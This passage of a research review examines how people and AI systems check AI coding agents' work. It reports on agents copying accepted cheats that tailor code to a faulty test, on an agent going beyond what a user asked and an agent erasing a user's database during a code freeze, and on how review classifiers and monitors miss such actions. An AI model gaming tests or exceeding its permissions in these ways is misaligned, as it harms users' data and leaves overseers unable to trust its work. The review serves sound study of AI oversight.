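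An AI model then read the agents' transcripts. In the sepsis teams, agents were less likely to test the whole program, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix this once they knew. Statistically, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but much less of the gap in the news task.

Adding reviewers did not reliably help. The researchers tried a separate reviewer for each coder, coders who reviewed each other, and a manager who reviewed everything. They also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the finished program, with permission to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. The clinic owner could ask for both in a sentence or two. We can only guess whether this would make the booking page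 safer, since the study covered only Claude models and none of its tasks involved access control.

### Cheating that spreads after acceptance

Agents that share their work can also learn bad habits from it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments in which agents solved programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code always failed. Agents had instructions to report such a problem instead of tailoring code to the test. Only AI agents took part. A program flagged suspected cheating, and AI models checked its findings.

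Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Working alone, it cheated 7% of the time. In teams, each agent could read a record of what its teammates had submitted and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The effect varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even when it could see an accepted cheat.

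An AI reviewer that read the submissions approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated anyway. Vaid suggests that agents get a working method from the record, as well as a sign of what the system permits. In a separate experiment, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

Warnings worked much better before a cheat was accepted than after. When an honest agent pointed out the faulty test and the rule in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record didn't say whether the cheat had passed, and 82% cheated if it said the cheat had been accepted. Vaid therefore recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Deleting a rejected cheat from the record might stop other agents from copying it, but this is untested.

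As with the contradictory tests described earlier, agents may well cheat less in ordinary work. But the results may matter even for someone who uses a single agent, because 72 of 84 agents copied an accepted cheat when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt. The clinic's agent would read its own earlier code whenever the owner asked for a change, and the owner would have accepted all of that code after seeing the tests pass.

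## Observations of AI review and approval in daily use

The researchers in the experiments above knew which programs were wrong, but a team reviewing its ordinary work does not know this in advance. Companies and outside researchers therefore record whether people act on an AI reviewer's comment, allow an agent's next step or merge its pull request.

By October 2025, OpenAI's code reviewer was checking more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company, as well as every pull request inside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain how they built it in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. The reviewer is part of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and draws on the earlier work on CriticGPT. It can run code and open any file in the repository, where a project's code is stored, whereas most earlier AI reviewers saw only the changed lines and perhaps a little surrounding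 code.

Access to the whole repository and the ability to run code would both help a reviewer find a flaw like the clinic's. The reviewer could look for a central permission check, and it could run the server and request another patient's appointment to see whether the server returns it. OpenAI found that GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms with these abilities than without them. Training the model specifically for review helped further, but the reviewer still has to guess what the developer intended.

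### When a comment is worth showing

OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall in exchange for higher precision. Developers stop using a reviewer that is slow or noisy, and then it catches nothing. Trębacz and colleagues want the expected benefit of a comment to outweigh its expected cost, which they write as:

P(correct) × C(saved) − C(human verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm)

The first term is the chance that the comment is right times the cost it would save. The second is the cost of having a person check it, and the third is the chance that it is wrong times the cost of a false alarm. The table uses invented numbers, which assume that an engineer earns $100 an hour and that a false alarm costs $15 in distraction and lost trust.

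| Comment | Chance it is right | Saved if right | Cost of checking | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Some users can't log in | 30% | $500 | $25 | +$114.50 |
| The same, but it takes an hour to check | 30% | $500 | $100 | +$39.50 |
| A page loads slowly | 30% | $60 | $25 | −$17.50 |
| A note in the code has a spelling mistake | 95% | $1 | $2 | −$1.80 |

The spelling comment is almost certainly right but not worth showing, whereas the login comment is well worth showing even though it is probably wrong. If checking takes 15 minutes, a comment about a $500 problem breaks even when it has an 8% chance of being right, while one about a $60 problem needs a 53% chance. The formula therefore favours precision when most possible comments concern small problems, or when false alarms make developers ignore later comments, but not in every case.

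The best setting for the clinic owner would be quite different. Suppose a leak of patient records would cost $5,000 and the owner must pay a tester $100 to check a comment. The comment is worth showing if it has even a 3% chance of being right. If it includes a web address the owner can type in to check the problem, checking costs almost nothing. OpenAI lets users give the reviewer written instructions to report anything from only the most critical issues to as many findings as possible, but the owner would have to know to ask for the longer list.

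For the checks it uses in training, OpenAI reverses the priorities and tries to catch as many mistakes as possible, tolerating false alarms because no developer has to read them. Trębacz and colleagues warn against using one checker for both training and daily use, because a model trained too hard to satisfy an oversensitive checker might learn to write overcautious or stilted code.

### What authors did with the comments

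The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote by itself. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewer is similarly effective on AI-written code.

A code change is an imperfect sign that a comment was right. An author may ignore a correct comment because the problem is trivial, or accept a wrong one because asking Codex to make the change is easier than arguing. The seven-point gap could mean that the reviewer is less accurate on AI-written code, or that people who delegate the writing are less likely to follow up. OpenAI doesn't say how often the reviewer comments on human-written pull requests, so it's hard to tell whether 36% is high or low for AI-written ones.

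Programmers can find an AI reviewer's comments hard to judge even when they wrote the code. In a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz describes repeatedly thinking that a comment on earlier code was wrong, and finding only after an hour of study that "Codex was right and I was the fool". Experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired to rate the comments also struggled, because they hadn't written the code and weren't responsible for maintaining it. These difficulties cast some doubt on any measurement of the reviewer's precision, including OpenAI's.

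Trębacz and colleagues also varied how much computing the reviewer could use on a change. Even with a small fraction of the computing used to write the change, the reviewer caught a large share of the serious issues that people had already confirmed. This supports the idea that checking code can take less computing than writing it. But as the reviewer's computing was reduced, detection fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. One possible reason is that a model avoids the flaws it can easily recognise while writing, so the remaining flaws take it more computing to find.

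The same underlying model writes the code and reviews it. OpenAI watches for signs that the model is learning to write code whose flaws its own reviews miss, mainly by comparing how often the reviewer raises useful issues on AI-written and human-written pull requests. This comparison could show that the reviewer is getting worse at reviewing AI-written code. It is much less likely to reveal a type of flaw that the model has always missed, because the reviewer never comments on such flaws and its success rate doesn't fall.

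OpenAI also calls over-reliance a serious risk, and Trębacz says that people have already started to rely on the AI reviewer as proof that code is safe. Suppose ten pull requests each have a serious flaw, and a human reviewer catches half of them while the AI reviewer catches 60%. If they miss flaws independently, two get past both. If the human stops reading whenever the AI reports nothing, four get through, only one fewer than the human would miss alone. OpenAI reports, without giving numbers, that fewer merged pull requests now need later bug fixes, which suggests that over-reliance hasn't cancelled the benefit there.

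There is also some evidence from outside OpenAI that longer lists are worse. *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (Fatima, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) analysed 7,416 comments that automated reviewers left on 4,532 pull requests by agents. Where these reviewers commented more, the pull requests took longer to resolve and the average comment was less relevant. The extra comments may not have caused the delay, since difficult changes may both attract more comments and take longer. Earlier studies summarised in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found that developers adopt AI suggestions on agents' pull requests far less often than human ones.

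### Asking permission 720 times

A code reviewer checks work that already exists, but an agent can do harm while it is still working, for instance by deleting a database. Coding tools have usually dealt with this by asking the user for permission. In its default mode, Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit a specified folder and run local commands. It has to ask before doing anything else, even fetching a web page.

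Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe three ways in which users responded to frequent requests:

- Some switched to a mode with full access, in which the sandbox blocks nothing.
- Some wrote rules that approved far too much. A sizable minority of users inside OpenAI allowed every command that began with the word "python", which covers almost anything a program can do.
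- Some approved commands they didn't fully understand, because they lacked the expertise, were tired of reviewing, or both.

In OpenAI's alternative, a separate agent approves or refuses an action based on the user's request, the security policy and the action's likely effect. In an illustrative snapshot of internal use, Codex attempted 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Without the reviewer, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a user. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so users were interrupted three times instead of 720.

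When nearly all requests are harmless, an approval rate of 99% reveals almost nothing about how a reviewer handles the rest. If exactly seven of the 720 actions were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would refuse those seven and approve 99%. A reviewer who refused seven at random would also approve 99%, but would miss all seven dangerous actions more than nine times in ten. A reviewer who approved everything would reach 100%.

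To measure that, evaluators need actions they already know to be dangerous. OpenAI invented some, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations, and the automatic reviewer refused 90.3% of them. Invented cases may be easier or harder to catch than real ones. The reviewer also never examines what an agent does inside the sandbox, so it would not catch a missing permission check in the clinic's code.

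### People and classifiers with the same dangerous command

Anthropic has published similar figures for its coding agent, Claude Code. Users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Users evidently read some of what they are asked to approve. The higher rejection rate for plans doesn't prove that they neglect individual requests, because a user may reject a harmless plan that isn't what they wanted, while most single commands give little cause for objection.

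Many users have also reduced the number of requests they see. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some commands automatically. Most of these rules were about as broad as the "python" rule at OpenAI. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic tested people's attention more directly in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a practice environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic's automatic classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

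People also refused dangerous commands less often as a session went on, from about 17% of those that came early to about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. This drop is much better evidence of habit than an approval rate, because people should have refused all of these commands.

The testers had less to lose than real users, who might be more careful with their own files. Anthropic was also using the study to justify making the classifier the default. But real users could refuse several times the testers' 13.6% and still stop fewer commands than the classifier. Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers refused just six commands that the classifier had allowed.

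The classifier did slightly worse on mistakes from real work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that it missed 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" a pull request doesn't clearly permit an agent to overwrite the project's history. The classifier again lacked context that an attentive user could have supplied at once. Anthropic accepts that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for people who carefully review every action, and advises against using it to replace such review on high-stakes systems.

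It blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions, or 40 in every 10,000. These false alarms could easily outnumber the dangerous actions, but Claude usually responds to a block by trying another approach, so most false alarms don't inconvenience the user.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model judged that 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those using the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, since people may choose manual approval because their work is riskier, and both percentages exclude sessions that weren't flagged.

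Anthropic designed its classifier to ignore Claude's explanations of its own actions, so that Claude can't persuade it to approve something. Many other monitors read an agent's reasoning, but *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that this visible reasoning is becoming less reliable for oversight.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

People can also supervise an agent by watching it and stepping in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of them. Among people with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the period from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

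Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy: experienced users stop approving each step and instead intervene when something goes wrong. That seems plausible, since somebody who approves every step has less need to interrupt. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which requires some attention to what Claude is doing. Developers also do part of their supervision in advance. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, who set limits before an agent started and worked out plans with it.

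The technology news site The Decoder was less impressed, noting that experienced users give Claude Code more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Interruptions rose from 5% to 9% of turns, so more than nine in ten still ran without one. The figures also compare people with different amounts of experience, and those who keep using Claude Code for 750 sessions may have supervised it differently from the start. They don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments.

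People were less involved in harder work. Anthropic looked at individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, and found some form of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them, but users are also least likely to be able to judge the final result of such tasks. Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions and couldn't see any checks that customers made later, so the real level of involvement may be higher.

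### Who reviews agents' pull requests

Company data cover one firm's products, but researchers can get a broader view from GitHub, a website where many open-source projects keep their code and discuss changes in public. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in fairly popular projects. They found no recorded review for 61%, review only by AI for 23%, and some human participation in 16%.

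These figures are less alarming when compared with those for human authors. In projects with pull requests from both agents and humans in the sample, people took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' and 31% of the humans'. The lack of a recorded review also doesn't prove that nobody read the change, because a maintainer can read and merge it without leaving a comment.

On agents' pull requests in those projects, 26% of human comments were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human-written pull requests. Someone could give such an instruction after reading the code carefully or without reading it at all. Duma and colleagues' category for ordinary human review also includes remarks as brief as "thanks", so the 16% is a generous estimate of the share of pull requests that a human evaluated.

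*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* includes an analysis of 2,860 GitHub projects that use agents. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had received no human review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the figure of about 14% for human-written pull requests. The median time to merge rose from about 20 minutes to two or three hours for agents' pull requests, and from about five hours to eight for human-written ones.

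Whether these reviews were independent depends on who counts as the author. The table shows who took part, averaged across projects over the whole period. The shares without review are higher than the recent figures above because the averages include the early months and weight small and large projects equally.

| People who took part in the review | Agents' pull requests | Human-written pull requests |
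| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who started the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the person who started the agent counts as the author, somebody independent reviewed 25% of the agents' pull requests and 48% of the human-written ones. If the agent counts as the author and that person as a reviewer, the share of agents' pull requests that were reviewed rises to 66%. The second way of counting has some merit for finding defects, because the person didn't write the code and may see it fresh. The first is more useful for the other purposes of review, such as making sure that at least two people understand a change.

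Findings also differ on how much discussion agents' pull requests receive. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, half of the agents' pull requests had no review comments, compared with 38% of human-written ones. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of five agents received more comments on average than human-written ones, although those from all five were merged faster. A study of 278,790 review conversations, summarised in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code. Reviewers may skip more of the agents' pull requests but spend longer on those they review. Automated comments may also explain some of the difference, since Duma and colleagues found that AI tools wrote 72% of the comments on agents' pull requests.

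### Reviewers who approve more and comment less

The share of pull requests that get a review can rise while each review becomes less thorough. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by AI agents on GitHub, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025. They divided each person's reviews into ten stages of experience. From the first stage to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of line-specific comments per review fell from 1.01 to 0.79. The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half.

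Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned that the agents deserved more trust, a growing backlog may have pushed them towards approval, or they may have started approving out of habit. The longer waits are consistent with a backlog. Yu and colleagues favour habit under a growing workload, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. They argue that reviewers who had only come to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as closely.

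That argument isn't very strong, because an approval needs fewer comments than a request for changes. If the agents' code got better, careful reviewers would also approve more of it and find less to comment on. All the main agents received updates during those months, and the study did not measure code quality.

Some other evidence suggests that approval didn't rise simply because the agents improved. Reviewers' experience predicted approval better than the date did, whereas better agents should have raised approval for new and experienced reviewers alike. The pull requests also didn't get noticeably smaller. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general. But a reviewer who learns which of an agent's mistakes to look for would also get faster and more confident with experience. To separate skill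 from habit, someone would have to follow the approved changes and count their flaws.

### Flaws nobody found

Such a count would include only the flaws that somebody eventually noticed, and most of the company data has the same limit. OpenAI tested its reviewer on issues that people had already confirmed, so it could measure how many known problems the reviewer missed, but not how many problems everyone had missed. A fall in later bug fixes could mean that fewer faults get through review, or that fewer people understand the code well enough to notice them.

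In principle, the overlap between what two checkers find can help estimate how many flaws both missed. If they miss flaws independently, the total number of flaws is roughly the number the first found, times the number the second found, divided by the number both found. Anthropic's experiment can be used to test this method because the true number of dangerous commands was known to be 1,053. People caught 143, the classifier caught 937, and both caught 137 of the same commands. The formula gives a total of 978, which implies that both missed 35 commands, but the actual number was 110.

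The estimate is too low because the errors were not independent. People caught 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed. An AI reviewer and an engineer who has come to rely on it would probably share even more errors, so their agreement would make the code look safer than it is.

Anthropic could count the misses because it had planted the commands. A company can plant flaws in code in the same way, but it will learn only about the kinds of flaw that someone thought to plant. If an AI reviewer overlooked the missing check in the clinic's booking page, the records would contain a review without comments, a quick merge and no later bug fix, just as they would for a secure page.

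## Surveys of who checks AI-written code and how

Company logs and GitHub records mostly cover professional programmers. Somebody like the clinic owner, who publishes a page without opening a pull request, leaves few records for researchers to count. Researchers can survey such people about what they did before the software went live, although the answers depend on memory and honesty.

*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) compares survey responses from three groups of 54 people who said they vibe code. The first group had no programming training or professional experience, the second were novices who had done some courses or small projects, and the third had professional or academic coding experience. The researchers recruited everyone through Prolific, a website where people sign up for research studies.

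### Similar opinions of the code, different habits

The three groups had similar opinions of AI-written code. Participants rated six statements about it from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), for example that it is often fragile or that it looks correct but hides deeper problems. The median answers were all between 3 and 4, and no difference between the groups was statistically significant. The study was designed to detect medium-sized differences, so smaller ones may exist.

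The groups differed more in how they dealt with errors. The table shows the median answers to five statements about checking and debugging. The last column gives the effect size, the share of the variation in ranked answers that group membership accounts for.

| Statement | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals | Effect size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I ask the AI again instead of debugging by hand | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4.5% |
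| I sometimes give up debugging because I can't understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 | 6.8% |
| I run the code without checking it first | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.0% |
| I test or review the code carefully before using it | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.5% |
| I usually run the code once to see if it works | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.0% |

Only the first two differences were statistically significant, and both were fairly small. In each case, over 93% of the variation in answers was between people in the same group, so many non-developers must have answered much as professionals did.

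Respondents also reported how often they check AI-written code before using it. About 45% of professionals said they always do, and about 45% of novices said they often do. Non-developers generally reported checking less often, and only their group included people who said they never check.

This seems to conflict with the fourth row of the table, where all three groups tended to agree that they test or review code carefully. Respondents may have counted whatever checking they were able to do as testing or reviewing. The clinic owner, who tried out every screen, could honestly agree with that statement.

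### The "perception–action gap"

Fawzy and colleagues call this pattern a possible "perception–action gap". People at every level of experience seem to know that AI-written code can be flawed, but the ability to find and fix flaws depends on experience. The researchers present this as a hypothesis because they asked people about their habits and didn't watch them work or test their skill.

They also suggest other explanations. People may share an opinion of AI-written code because they have heard the same public warnings, without knowing what to look for. The statements were general, so someone could agree that the code hides deeper problems without ever having thought of a missing permission check. Asking the AI again may simply be an efficient way to fix an error.

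I think the kind of project matters too. In this sample, 69% of professionals used vibe coding for work, compared with 28% of non-developers, who more often used it for hobbies. It's reasonable to check a quiz for a birthday party less carefully than a payroll program. The survey didn't compare people building the same thing, so it can't separate the effect of the project from the effect of ability.

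A follow-up analysis suggests that practice matters. People who spent more hours a week coding without vibe coding checked AI-written code more often and were less likely to ask the AI again instead of debugging. Once the researchers accounted for those hours, and for how long and how much people had vibe coded, the group a person belonged to no longer made a significant difference. But the estimate is imprecise, and a professional's odds of checking more often could be anywhere from 17% lower to more than twice as high as a comparable non-developer's. None of the factors was significantly associated with giving up in confusion.

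Of 96 people who classified their own experience twice, about four weeks apart, 25 gave a different answer the second time, which makes the boundaries between the groups somewhat uncertain. Only one of the 25 switched between non-developer and professional, however, so the comparison between those two groups should be fairly sound.

### People who skip checks and people who supervise closely

Accounts that people publish themselves suggest less careful checking than the later survey does. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), by the same three researchers, draws on 518 accounts of vibe coding from 101 blogs, forums, articles and similar sources. Many described people who skipped testing, used the AI's output unchanged or asked the AI to check its own work. In the later survey, the median respondent in every group disagreed with running code unchecked.

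Much of this difference probably comes from how the researchers chose the sources. They looked for behaviour such as accepting code with little or no review, and they excluded experienced developers who applied critical oversight without skipping checks. The review is good evidence that people skip checks and of how they describe doing so, but not of how common this is.

A study of experienced developers suggests the opposite. For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), Huang, Reyna and colleagues watched 13 developers use coding agents on their own tasks for 45 minutes each and surveyed another 99. All had at least three years of professional experience.

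Nine of the 13 were working in areas they knew well, and they carefully reviewed every change the agent made. They also limited how much it did at once. Two developers had plans of about 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at a time. In the survey, people reported changing the agent's code about half the time, and none said agents were suitable for working completely on their own.

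Three of the observed developers let the agent lead on tasks outside their expertise. They watched the agent's decisions and the program's output, but didn't necessarily read the code. Two of them refused to let the agent install software packages, and another fixed faulty code using a debugger, a tool for examining a program as it runs. So even an experienced developer may judge unfamiliar code mostly by what it does, though they have much better tools than the clinic owner and are more suspicious.

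The title of Huang and colleagues' study is too sweeping, since Fawzy and colleagues found 54 people with professional or academic coding experience who say they vibe code. Huang and colleagues found most of their 13 developers through their own networks. For the survey, they emailed 4,141 people active in AI-related projects on GitHub, and 249 responded. They accept that recruiting this way favoured people who like AI. It may also have favoured people interested enough in their working methods to answer questions about them.

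### What companies report

Companies may have rules about review that individual developers lack. The publisher LeadDev surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, as Kerner (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

In that survey, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that the same agents wrote, but 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it. If the same people answered both questions, at least 29% reported both kinds of review.

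People who review code manually don't always understand it. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. When asked how well they understood such changes, 58% said they grasped the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests, so at most 31% claimed to understand more. Just 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change will affect the rest of the system.

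Lack of time is part of the reason. In the survey, 45% considered review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 67% said pull requests had grown. But companies could also direct the available time better, since 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny, and only 14% said their organisations had clear standards for reviewing AI-written code and applied them consistently.

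Of the respondents, 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. This helps remove false alarms but doesn't catch flaws the tool misses. Only 22% said their organisation tracked defects that reach users, so few organisations would learn how many flaws were missed.

The sponsor benefits if companies see review as a bottleneck or worry about agents reviewing their own work. These interests can influence which questions a survey includes, though they don't make the answers false. I trust the results on poor understanding more than the exact ranking of bottlenecks, partly because respondents had little reason to exaggerate how poorly they understood code they were approving.

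Respondents were also asked who is responsible when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. The most common answer was the person who requested the change (48%), while 14% chose the person who approved it. By that standard, the clinic owner, who requested the change, would be responsible for a flaw they could not have seen.

### Trust that depends on checking

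The largest recent survey is Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), with 30,903 responses. Stack Overflow is a website where programmers ask and answer questions. According to Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), 83% of respondents use at least one AI tool at work, and 55% of daily users spend at least two hours a day with such tools. A total of 14,304 people answered a question about how much they trust AI output:

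| Answer | Share |
| --- | --- |
| I trust it when I can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| I don't trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I don't use AI | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow reports that 87% of respondents have some trust in AI output, compared with 31% the year before. It gets the 87% by adding up the four answers that mention trust in some circumstances. The comparison is misleading because the answer options changed. The 2025 question was about trust in the accuracy of AI output, and The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* reported that 33% trusted it. A developer who checks everything could have answered "no" in 2025 and "when I can easily verify it" in 2026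 without changing their mind.

It's also unclear what people consider easy to verify. The clinic owner would probably have considered the booking page easy, since trying every screen took only a few minutes. People who can program make the same mistake. One participant in Perry and colleagues' experiment submitted insecure code because it had passed a test.

Developers seem to use AI more where they can judge the result. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI use it to generate code in areas they know, and only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. Non-developers can't limit themselves this way because they have no familiar area of code.

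Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports an earlier, smaller survey about agents. Of the 1,100 developers and other professionals who answered in April, 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own, and 60% said they blocked agents from making changes without approval. These answers don't necessarily contradict the logs, because someone whose tool approves some commands automatically, as many Claude Code users' tools do, can still truthfully say that the agent never runs entirely on its own.

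### The causes practitioners give

These surveys provide little information about why people check less than they think they should. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* looks for causes in articles and Reddit discussions from 2025 and 2026. The researchers used AI models to label the claims in a sample of 3,100 documents, then worked out by hand how the claimed causes were related.

Most accounts start with agents producing more code than reviewers can read, so reviewers either skim or spend more of their day reviewing. Those who spend more time reviewing find it tiring. One wrote that after a few hours "I'm more drained" than after coding for twice as long. They also write less code themselves, and many practitioners believe people learn to review by writing code. Skimming teaches reviewers little too, so both responses could make later reviews worse.

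Like Spinellis, practitioners worry that polished-looking code is harder to review. Some compensate by being deliberately suspicious, and one treats AI-written code like the work of a junior developer who is "super confident, but only moderately competent". This catches more mistakes but takes longer, which worsens the shortage of time.

Another cause is that the code has no author who can explain it. Practitioners say that working out its purpose is slow and discouraging, and that reviews are less reliable when the reviewer does not know the purpose, even if the reviewer tries hard.

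If the main problem is the volume of changes, it would help to have people approve only the risky ones. Practitioners expect this to speed up review, and expect a rule that people must approve everything to slow it down. If the main problem is that changes come without a stated purpose, a short note on what each one is for would help even if the volume stayed the same. Practitioners also expect review to be faster if AI does all of it, but some say AI catches real defects while others say it misses serious ones and creates false confidence.

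The LeadDev answers fit the accounts of volume and missing context, and the link Fawzy and colleagues found between coding practice and checking fits the worry about skill. But the analysis covers what people write about code review, which may differ from what they do. Its researchers acknowledge that their sources overrepresent vocal early adopters, that companies with products to sell wrote some of them, and that AI may have written others. Many writers could also be repeating a popular explanation, so the number who give a cause isn't good evidence that it is correct.

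### Why the answers differ

The surveys had different respondents and questions. The table also includes a survey of over 1,100 professional developers by Sonar, another company that sells tools for checking code.

| Source | Who took part | What "checking" meant | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fawzy and colleagues, 2026 | 54 professionals who vibe code | Checking AI-written code before using it | About 45% always do |
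| Sonar | Over 1,100 professional developers | Verifying AI-written code before committing it (saving it to the project's history) | 48% always do |
| LeadDev | 377 engineers and leaders | Developers manually reviewing AI-written code before merging | 82% say this happens for most or all of it |
| Huang and colleagues | 13 experienced developers, observed | Reading the agent's changes | Nine reviewed every change |

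The 82% combines "most" with "all", so it is not directly comparable with the two much lower figures for people who always check. It also describes what developers in general do, so a manager could answer with the company's rules in mind. Duma and colleagues looked for recorded reviews on GitHub and found that people had taken part in reviewing just 16% of agents' pull requests. Companies may well be stricter than open-source projects, and some people read a change without leaving a comment, but these differences may not explain the whole gap.

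The first two results are close, but that is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it seems. The 45% comes from only 54 professionals, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from about a third to nearly 60%. Both surveys also relied on self-reports, so both could be wrong in the same direction.

The meaning of "checking" can be unclear even within one survey. Fawzy and colleagues defined vibe coding as judging code mainly by running it. If 45% of the professionals always read the code first, they were hardly vibe coding by that definition. Either many of them counted running the code as a check, or they used "vibe coding" to mean any work with an AI assistant.

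People also tend to give answers that make them look responsible. This tendency is probably stronger among professionals, because approving unread code is a lapse for them but not for a hobbyist. Suppose 30% of professionals and 30% of non-developers check every time. If a fifth of the other professionals falsely say "always", the survey will show 44% of professionals and 30% of non-developers, even though both groups behave the same way. Fawzy and colleagues kept their survey anonymous to reduce this effect, but they acknowledge that professionals may have underreported their weaker habits. Being watched can have a similar effect, so the nine developers who reviewed every change may do so less consistently when no researcher is present. Someone writing a blog post about vibe coding may have the opposite incentive, since not reading the code makes the story interesting.

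Stack Overflow's survey has far more respondents, but a large sample doesn't correct for who chooses to answer. Our World in Data points out that frequent users of Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey. Over half of respondents didn't answer the question about trust, and those who did may have stronger views about AI. The question about AI use also changed in 2026, from use in the "development process" to use at work, so even the trend in AI use is uncertain.

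Fawzy and colleagues recommend following up with observation or with records of what people do. Researchers could make this easier by surveying people about one recent change instead of their general habits. They could ask whether the person opened the changed files, what they tried and how long they spent, then compare the answers with the coding tool's log. This would be most useful for studying non-developers, whose checking has so far been measured almost entirely through self-reports.

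## Case reports of software released without anyone reading the code

Case reports follow one program from the request to the failure, which surveys and logs of how much people check rarely do. They also separate two problems that are easy to confuse. In some cases, the unread code contained a flaw that a competent reader would have found. In others, the code was fine, but the agent had more power over live data than it needed, or a setting made private data public.

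### A freeze that froze nothing

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who invests in software companies, spent nine days building a web app on Replit, a platform that hosts software and provides an AI agent to write it. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he asked the agent for a front end (the part users see) for a database of business contacts. He later told the agent to freeze the code, and returned to find that it had erased the database. According to Fortune (2025), the lost data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

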